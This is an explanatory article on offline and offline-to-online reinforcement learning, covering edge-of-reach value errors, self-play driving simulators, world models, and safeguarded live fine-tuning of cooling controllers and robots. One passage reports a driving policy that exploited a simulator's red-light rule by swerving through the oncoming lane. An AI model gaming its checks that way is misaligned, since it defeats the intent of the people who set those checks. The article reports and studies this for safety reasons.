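With a learned model, the policy can try unrecorded actions and see a predicted result, instead of relying on an extrapolated value. The usual method subtracts a penalty λu from the reward r, where u measures how much the model's networks disagree. If three networks predict temperatures of 24.8, 25.0 and 25.2°C, their standard deviation is about 0.16, and with λ = 5 the penalty is 0.8. If they predict 23, 25 and 27°C, the penalty is 8.2. MOReL instead stops the imagined run once the disagreement is too large.

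Imagined runs are short because the model's errors add up. If its predictions drift 0.1°C too low at every five-minute step, they could be 1.2°C too low after an hour.

If errors in the model are the main problem, a perfect model should solve it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the fitted model with the true rules of the simulated environment and leaving everything else unchanged. The table gives scores on a scale where 100 is about expert level. RAVL is the researchers' own method.

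| Robot and data | Leading method, fitted model | Same method, true rules | RAVL, true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, medium skill | 107 | 17 | 102 |
| Hopping, medium and expert | 113 | 6 | 107 |
| Walking, medium skill | 88 | 7 | 101 |
| Running, medium skill | 75 | 72 | 76 |

On most of the hopping and walking data, policies trained with the perfect model failed because the imagined runs were short. For example, if a server room's records never go above 24°C and the room can warm by at most 1°C per step, a policy trained on imagined runs of three steps can reach temperatures between 26 and 27°C only at the last step. It never acts from those temperatures, so training never corrects its estimate of their value. But that estimate is still used in the target for the step before. If it is too high, the policy learns to head for 27°C, and the overestimate spreads to other states, as it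 does in ordinary offline learning.

Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. The rewards in their experiments stayed below 10, but the value estimates would have required rewards of around 100 million. In a small test environment, correcting the values of the edge-of-reach states alone fixed the problem, though these made up only 0.4% of the values used. Uncertainty penalties had been hiding the problem by accident, because a fitted model is usually least certain far from the records, where most edge-of-reach states are. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears. RAVL instead trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate.

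The result means that a developer who improves a fitted model can end up with a worse policy, and may not notice until the policy is running. It isn't an argument against accurate simulators, because a policy that practises for full-length episodes in a perfect simulator is doing ordinary online learning, which has no such edge. Sims and colleagues add that fitted models are very accurate on the standard benchmarks, so model errors matter little there. The owner of a real plant would probably have to deal with both model errors and the problem at the edge.

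### Dangers that nobody has recorded

Simulators have a clear advantage where records are missing. For example, a simulator can model a data centre with every computer at full load and half the fans broken on the hottest day of the century.

Meta says it used a physics simulator in its cooling project partly because the simulator let it train on conditions absent from its historical data. It expects this to make the policy more reliable in unusual events. The simulator also allows a quick start in new data centres, which have no logs. Offline learning would have to wait for logs or use another building's.

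Meta's policy has directly controlled the airflow in a pilot region since 2021, and the company reports that temperatures never left the permitted range. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Zhan and colleagues that policies trained in simulators have had hardly any success in real data centres. However, Meta's policy sets how much air the supply fans deliver, so the simulator can be fairly coarse. Zhan and colleagues' policy coordinated up to 11 cooling units in one room, where the location of the heat matters. Meta also had the geometry, materials and equipment specifications of its own buildings, and can spread the cost of building a simulator over many sites.

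Driving is the most extreme example of easily generated simulated experience. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow without any human driving data. In *self-play*, copies of the policy control all the road users, so the traffic gets more skilful as the policy does. The simulator gave each copy different priorities, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Early in training, the copies left their lanes and crashed.

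The policy drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000, not counting the work of writing the simulator. No fleet could record that much driving at that price, and none would deliberately send drivers the wrong way down a street to collect data. The finished policy averaged 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents and beat the best specialised policies on three outside benchmarks. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios taken from real traffic, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five.

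But these benchmarks are simulations too. The policy also received a list of the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users instead of camera images. *Pictura* (2026) points out that hardly any on-board sensors can supply such information. Gigaflow is cheap partly because it leaves out the difficult task of perception. Producing realistic images would slow the simulator down, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes this trade-off between speed and fidelity as common to driving simulators.

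### How a simulator's errors reach the policy

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach for the Estonian city of Tartu, where they want to run the policy on a real car. They trained on a detailed map with 436 km of lanes. At first, the simulated cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds because the simulator had no limit on grip, so they added one.

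They also varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% in either direction, without giving the policy this information. Policies trained without the variation steered too much or too little when moved to CARLA, a more detailed simulator, and made no meaningful progress there. If a policy can fail when moved from one simulator to another, moving it to a real car calls for at least as much caution. Adding the variation takes little effort, though, and a policy trained on many slightly different simulated cars depends less on any one of them being accurate.

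Random variation doesn't help when the simulator's rules are wrong. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any car that crossed the line. The policy learned to drive round the end of the line through the oncoming lane. About 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected in CARLA were of this kind. Most of the others occurred because the two simulators define running a red light differently. On the main CARLA test, the policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less training, so the simulator is not the only possible cause of the gap.

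Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that self-play can also produce policies that drive well among themselves but follow conventions incompatible with human drivers. As their title suggests, a small amount of recorded human driving can help. The recordings provide information about how people behave, which the simulator lacks.

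A developer with both an imperfect simulator and some records can combine them more systematically. *COSBO* (Kargar and Kyrki, 2024) sets the simulator to recorded states and generates new steps from there. It trains the policy on both the recorded and the generated steps, but lowers the estimated values of the policy's actions in the simulator and raises those of recorded actions. On hopping and walking robots, this beat CQL and two methods that fit their own models, even when the simulator's robot had a tenth or three times the mass of the target robot. However, the target robot was also simulated.

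### World models

The newest learned simulators predict what a camera would see after each action, so they could supply the images that Gigaflow lacks. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained one called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded play of *Minecraft*, a game in which players dig for materials and make tools. The goal was to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

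The world model first learned to predict the next video frame from the previous frames and the player's actions. The researchers then added a policy that copied the players and a network that predicted rewards. Finally, they trained the policy inside the world model, starting from recorded scenes and penalising it for straying too far from the copied behaviour. The policy had copied clips in which players succeeded at a task, but the world model learned from clips drawn evenly from all the recordings, because a model trained mainly on successes would predict success too often.

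In the real game, the policy made an iron pickaxe in 29% of the hour-long episodes, compared with 11% for a policy that copied the players and started from a large pretrained model. It found a diamond in about seven of 1,000 episodes (0.7%), which no earlier policy had done from recordings alone. The earlier system in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) could practise in the game itself, and all its agents found a diamond within 100 million steps. Recordings and a world model therefore made the task possible, but success was still far from reliable.

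People who tried to play inside the world model completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with five for the best earlier model. But its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, so things that leave the screen for longer may come back changed, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed as well. Training the model took at least 256 specialised processors but little labelled data. When given the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it still predicted the effects of actions with over 80% of the accuracy it gained from having them all. Ordinary video could therefore supply much of the training data such a model needs.

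The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes robotics researchers' hope that world models can replace slow and risky physical practice. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports gains on a real two-armed robot, whose policy practised in a world model trained on 80 real runs. Over four tasks, including stacking cups and inserting test tubes, its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than that of a policy that had only copied demonstrations. The gain was 12 points smaller when the policy practised in a less carefully adjusted version of the model.

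Such models can ignore the commands they receive and still show a plausible success. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes filters that remove imagined runs in which the robot's movements don't match its commands or the task makes no progress. In a simulated task, even with the better of two world models, only 553 of 3,000 runs passed the first round of filtering and 365 of 3,000 passed the second. That model raised the policy's success rate from 52% to 65%, and the other raised it to 57%.

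Pretraining on general video does not remove the need for local data, either. In *WorldSample* (2026), a pretrained model performed poorly on the target robot until the researchers adapted it with demonstrations and new runs on that robot. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared imagined and real runs of three policies on three tasks and found that the tasks tended to be easier in the world models. Such a model may still rank policies correctly, but a developer who relied on its success rates would deploy a policy too soon.

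## Adding a limited amount of live practice

Many working systems train a policy on records and then let it practise on the real system for a limited time. One reason for this offline-to-online training is that a policy trained only on records keeps any mistake the records cannot correct. Suppose a plant's usual setting is worth 10 and an untried setting is worth 8, but the network estimates the untried one at 12. A fixed policy would always choose the untried setting. If the policy keeps learning, and each trial moves the estimate halfway to the observed value, the estimate falls to 10 after one trial and 9 after two. The policy then returns to the usual setting, having run the plant at the worse one for two intervals.

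Live practice also lets a policy adapt to changes in the system. Luo and colleagues observe that a chiller loses efficiency over months or years as scale and dirt build up inside it, and recovers at once when somebody cleans it. Live practice can also let a policy outperform the people whose actions were recorded. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π∗0.6* that imitation can at best match its demonstrations, whereas learning from its own attempts can make a robot faster than a person operating it remotely.

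The usual steps are as follows.

1. Train a policy on the records, generally together with a value function.
2. Check it, using estimates from the records or a few test runs.
3. Let it run the system for a set period, with safeguards, and store the results.
4. Update the policy on the new data, often mixed with the old records.
5. Check the new version and repeat until the live budget runs out.

Researchers call steps 3 and 4 *fine-tuning*. Some methods update the policy after every action, while others wait until the end of each period.

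### The drop when fine-tuning begins

A fairly good policy often gets worse when live practice begins, before it improves. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) suggests that the cause is encountering states unlike those the policy trained on. According to the same paper, any algorithm that discards the records will have an initial drop on at least one combination of task and data set.

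A drop in performance can be dangerous with robots. *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how overestimated values for unfamiliar actions can pull the policy toward those actions and destroy what it learned from demonstrations, making the robot move unpredictably. Their method samples several action sequences from the current policy, trains the policy to copy those with high estimated values, and limits the size of each update. It reached a 96.7% success rate on real tasks within 50,000 steps of live training.

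*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to measure the drop. Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π, π₀ the policy trained on records, and π₁, π₂ and so on its later versions.

- baseline = the higher of J(π₀) and the average return in the records
- drop = lowest J(πₙ) − baseline
- gain = highest J(πₙ) − lowest J(πₙ)

The best performance reached is baseline + drop + gain. Suppose the records average 60, the pretrained policy scores 70, and fine-tuning takes it down to 40 and then up to 95. The baseline is 70, the drop is −30 and the gain is 55, so the best performance is 70 − 30 + 55 = 95. A paper that reported only the starting and final scores would show an improvement of 25 but omit the fall to 40, which would have affected anyone who depended on the system during fine-tuning.

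Developers can limit the drop in performance by preserving what the pretrained policy has learned. For example, they can let it gather data for a while before updating it, or keep the pessimistic penalty from offline training. They can also mix the recorded data into every update, sometimes half and half with new data. Li, Ni and colleagues predicted that developers should preserve whichever performs better, the pretrained policy or the recorded behaviour, and tested this in 63 simulated settings. Methods centred on the pretrained policy won in 24 of the 32 settings where that policy was better, and methods centred on the records won in 19 of the 23 where the recorded behaviour was better. In the other eight settings, the two were about equal, and the predicted tie occurred in only two.

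These comparisons concern how well the policy learns, and the method that learns best may be unacceptable on a real system. One of the record-based methods discards the pretrained policy and starts from a random network, with the records as extra training data. On one simulated task, it did much better than a method that kept the policy. At a real plant, it would put an untrained policy in charge, which training on records was supposed to avoid.

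### Counting the policies that gather data

Methods differ greatly in how often they change the policy that acts on the system. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, proposed counting these changes. If a method deploys I distinct policies and each gathers B steps of data, it collects I × B steps in total. A method is *sample-efficient* if I × B is low and *deployment-efficient* if I is low.

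| Method | Distinct policies that gather data |
|---|---|
| Purely offline learning | 1 |
| BREMEN, Matsushima and colleagues' method | 5–10 |
| Luo and colleagues' cooling controller | about 45 at each site |
| ME-TRPO, an online method with a learned model | 100–300 |
| SAC, a standard online method | 500,000–1,000,000 |

(The cooling figure follows from daily retraining over about 45 days in control. The others come from simulated robots, so the comparison is rough.)

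BREMEN starts with a random policy and no data. After collecting each batch of data, it fits several models of the robot and uses them to train a copy of the last policy, making small updates so that the new policy stays close to the data. The new policy then collects the next batch. SAC needed far fewer steps of data than BREMEN, but it changed its policy after every step.

The number of policies deployed matters because somebody should check each one before it runs. If a check takes a day, ten policies need ten days and a million need about 2,700 years. But a low count does not make live practice harmless, because the count doesn't measure how long each policy acts or how badly. BREMEN's first policy acts at random for 100,000 or 200,000 steps. At a cooling plant, with five minutes per step, 100,000 steps would take almost a year. Matsushima and colleagues acknowledge that even a few deployments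 may involve some risk.

### The cooling trials in full

Luo and colleagues' trials at two commercial sites, published in 2022, used a design in the middle of this range. The team had less than a year of plant records, collected under hand-written rules. Because the rules always responded to the same conditions in the same way, many settings hardly varied. The first networks therefore learned to predict energy use from the plant's condition alone. Their errors on the records were small, but they were no use for choosing settings.

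To detect this, the engineers wrote a few dozen tests based on known facts about chiller plants, such as that two chillers use more energy than one when a building needs little cooling. They decided whether to install a new model mainly by its score on these tests, not by its prediction error. They also cut the sensor inputs from 176 to 50, which helped the networks learn the effects of most settings. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps, which use a lot of power, affected total energy use. The team solved this by training only on data from days when the learned controller ran the plant, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data. The engineers could use the old records to get the controller started and to find facts for the tests, but they had to replace them with live data in training.

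The controller explored on 5% of its steps, or about 14 times a day. Before every action, the software took the networks' average prediction for each sensor reading and added the spread of their predictions as a safety margin. Suppose a water temperature must stay below 7.2°C. If the networks predict 6.9°C on average with a spread of 0.2°C, the total is 7.1°C and the software allows the action. If the spread is 0.5°C, the total is 7.4°C and the software rejects the action.

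Simple rules, rather than the networks, set the number of chillers, because chillers were not supposed to switch on or off more than once in two hours and the model covered only the next 15 minutes. The old controller remained on standby throughout. It took over automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than the permitted amount or found no permissible action, and staff could switch back to it at any time. Only a person could then return control to the learned policy.

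Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily and left the first two hours after each switch out of the comparison. Part of the savings of about 9% and 13% came from running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less. The learned controller saved less on hot days with high demand, when the equipment was near capacity and it had few options left. The engineers had tuned the old rules before the trials, so an average plant might save more.

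This design fully keeps only one of the three advantages claimed for learning from records, which is not having to build a simulator. Luo and colleagues note that a physics model takes substantial work, which is hard to justify for an older building. Without a simulator, though, they could not try out changes safely or measure which of their fixes had helped, and they list simulators among their ideas for future work.

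Adding live practice only partly preserves the saving in real-world trials. The plants stayed in service and used less energy during the trials, but each site still needed three months of them. The original safety advantage is lost, because about 45 partially trained versions of the policy ran each plant. The limits, the building's own checks and the old controller protected the occupants instead. This worked partly because small violations were tolerable, and the hand-written rules also caused some.

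### Robots that practise after training

If a robot has no old controller to fall back on, its developers have to build one. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations to train a policy for the task, a *recovery policy* that moves the robot out of trouble, and a model that predicts failures, all before any live practice. They focused on failures that need a person to step in, such as a broken object or a ball out of reach.

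Before each action, the model predicts the chance of failure over the next few steps and adds these chances up, with less weight on later ones:

risk = p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …

In an invented example where the chances of failure are 5, 10 and 20% and γ is 0.9, the risk is 0.05 + 0.09 + 0.162, or about 0.30. This exceeds the example's limit of 0.25, so the recovery policy would act instead of the task policy. Only the task policy learns from the live data. The recovery policy and the failure model stay fixed because there are too few failures to retrain them reliably.

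On a real robot arm, Li, Lei and colleagues ran 50 practice episodes for each of three tasks: pushing an object past a wall, pushing one around a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball on uneven turf. The protected learner had 73.1% fewer failures than the same learner without protection. Its return rose by 11.3% on average during practice. The unprotected learner's return rose by about 15%, but from a lower start, and it finished lower on two of the three tasks. The returns varied a lot, so the evidence for fewer failures is stronger than the evidence for better learning.

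In simulation, where each task allowed a million steps of practice, the method reduced failed episodes by 43.6% on average, but that can still leave many failures. The numbers of failed episodes that remained are below, along with the results when a simpler risk estimate replaced the failure model.

| Simulated task | Failed episodes, full method | Failed episodes, simpler risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
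| Pushing within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 |
| Football within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 |
| Pushing a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 |
| Pushing around a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 |

The protection also needs examples of failure. For each real task, people spent 30 to 60 minutes recording demonstrations, including some in which they deliberately steered the robot into failures. These failures do little damage when the "fragile" object is only assumed to be fragile. With a real vase, recording them would cause some of the harm that the protection avoids during live practice.

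The robotics company Physical Intelligence used people as the safeguard. Its model π∗0.6 is a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Amin and colleagues first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. A separate value function learned to predict the number of steps left until success, as a negative number, with a large penalty for failure. The training software then labelled each action by its *advantage*:

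advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value afterwards − value before

Each step has a reward of −1. If a half-folded shirt has a value of −60 and ten steps later the value is −40, the advantage is −10 − 40 + 60, or 10, so the robot did better than expected. If the value is −55 instead, the advantage is −5. The policy learns from both good and bad actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the policy is given the "positive" label.

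For each new task, the team fine-tuned the model on demonstrations and then let the robot work. Some attempts were fully autonomous, and in others an operator could take over to correct a mistake. The team then retrained the value function and the policy on all the data for that task, starting from the original pretrained versions because this avoided gradual drift. One round was often enough for a significant improvement. By Matsushima and colleagues' count, this method is far closer to offline learning than the cooling controller was.

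On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, this live practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These results are strong evidence that live practice can improve performance beyond what even a very large set of demonstrations achieves.

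The study by Amin and colleagues is weaker evidence about safety, because its two measures, success rate and successes per hour, don't show how often an operator had to step in. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that developers also report the rate of human intervention and the number of physical interactions and safety incidents. Chen and colleagues regard continuous human correction as a drawback of such methods, and their own method works without it. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and do little for subtler qualities such as speed.

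### Testing or practising with a fixed budget

Time on the real system is limited, so testing policies leaves less time to improve them. Earlier work on how to use this limited time spent it only on finding the best finished policy, but the policy that performs best at the start may not be the one that improves most with practice.

*Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposed choosing between candidate policies while fine-tuning them. It used off-policy estimates only to decide the order in which to try them, since the estimates could be far from the true values even when they ranked the policies fairly well. A later version, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026), dropped those estimates.

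The later study trained 16 candidate policies on each data set, using four algorithms with four settings each. It allowed a million simulated steps in total, divided into 200 rounds, each with 4,000 steps for practice and 1,000 for testing. After each round, the software fitted a straight line to the candidate's latest scores and forecast how good it might become, with a wide margin if the scores were erratic. It then gave the next round to the candidate with the most promising forecast.

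In the results, 0 is the score of a policy that acts at random, and 100 is the best score any candidate could have reached.

| Use of the budget | Mazes | Hopping robot | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, no fine-tuning | 14.8 | 1.1 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tune one candidate, chosen at random | 67.0 | 53.0 | 64.3 |
| Fine-tune all 16 equally | 94.8 | 33.8 | 63.1 |
| Choose after every round | 97.3 | 87.2 | 82.3 |

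Dividing the budget equally gives each candidate only 12 or 13 rounds. That is plenty in the mazes, but the hopping robot improves only after a long warm-up. Choosing a candidate after every round did worse on some tasks where none showed early progress, because the software kept switching between them.

These results strongly support using live time for practice, at least in simulation. In the mazes, however, an average candidate scored −13.3 before fine-tuning, which is worse than acting at random. The method judges success only by the best policy found, so it ignores bad rounds along the way. On a real system, the early rounds of all 16 candidates would have consequences for somebody.

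### How fresh the data need to be

Language-model training allows finer control over how often the data-gathering policy changes. One common method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains a model on pairs of responses, one better than the other. In offline DPO, developers generate all the responses in advance. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) studies the range between offline and fully online training. One copy of the model writes the responses while another learns from them, and the software updates the writing copy every s training steps.

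If training takes 1,000 steps, s = 1 means that 1,000 successive versions of the model write responses, s = 100 means that ten do, and offline training uses one fixed set of responses. According to the paper, repeating DPO in a few rounds, with new responses each time, often gives better results than the offline form. A few refreshes can therefore help, even without a new version at every step. This finding applies only loosely to plants and robots. A poor written response uses some computing time and can be discarded, so these experiments measure how much fresh data helps but do not measure the harm of collecting it.

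### Whether a good start makes live learning safe

Some researchers think a good pretrained policy solves much of the safety problem. Chen and colleagues, for instance, describe keeping exploration close to the pretrained policy as a safe way to learn. But Li, Lei and colleagues consider existing offline-to-online methods unsafe on real robots, because a pretrained policy still has to explore, and exploring carries a high risk of failures that need a person to step in.

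Whether fine-tuning reduces total violations depends largely on how much performance drops at first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a policy trained on records breaks a safety limit in 3% of episodes, and that fine-tuning raises the rate to 10% for 50 episodes before lowering it to 1%. The policy causes five violations during the drop, compared with 105 in the earlier example of learning from scratch. By 225 episodes, its total equals what the original policy would have caused, and after that it is lower. But if the rate rises to 50% for 200 episodes, fine-tuning causes 100 violations, almost as many as learning from scratch. The existing methods that Li, Lei and colleagues tested in simulation did fail frequently during practice, although they started from pretrained policies.

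Later versions of a policy also need checking, even after a good start. Matsushima and colleagues consider it necessary to validate each policy before deployment, because safety methods often give no guarantees in practice when combined with neural networks. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 300 trials without a failure, and the result applies only to the version tested. Ten versions would need 3,000 trials, and testing a controller that changes every day this way is not feasible. Updating in rounds helps because it leaves time to check each version on the robot, as *Physical AI* recommends, but these checks will usually be much shorter than 300 trials.

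It is more practical to rely on parts that stay fixed while the policy learns, such as the limits and the old controller at the cooling plants or the recovery policy in *Failure-Aware RL*. How firmly these parts should intervene is still an open problem. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2026) explain that strict overrides cause abrupt changes that disrupt learning, while penalties allow smooth learning but give limited assurance of safety. Their method shifts gradually from the learner's action to a safer one as the risk rises. They tested it in simulation and on a real cart that balances a pole, where a failure does little harm. A fixed safeguard also doesn't learn from its mistakes, so a failure model trained without examples of some kind of accident may keep missing that kind however long the policy practises.
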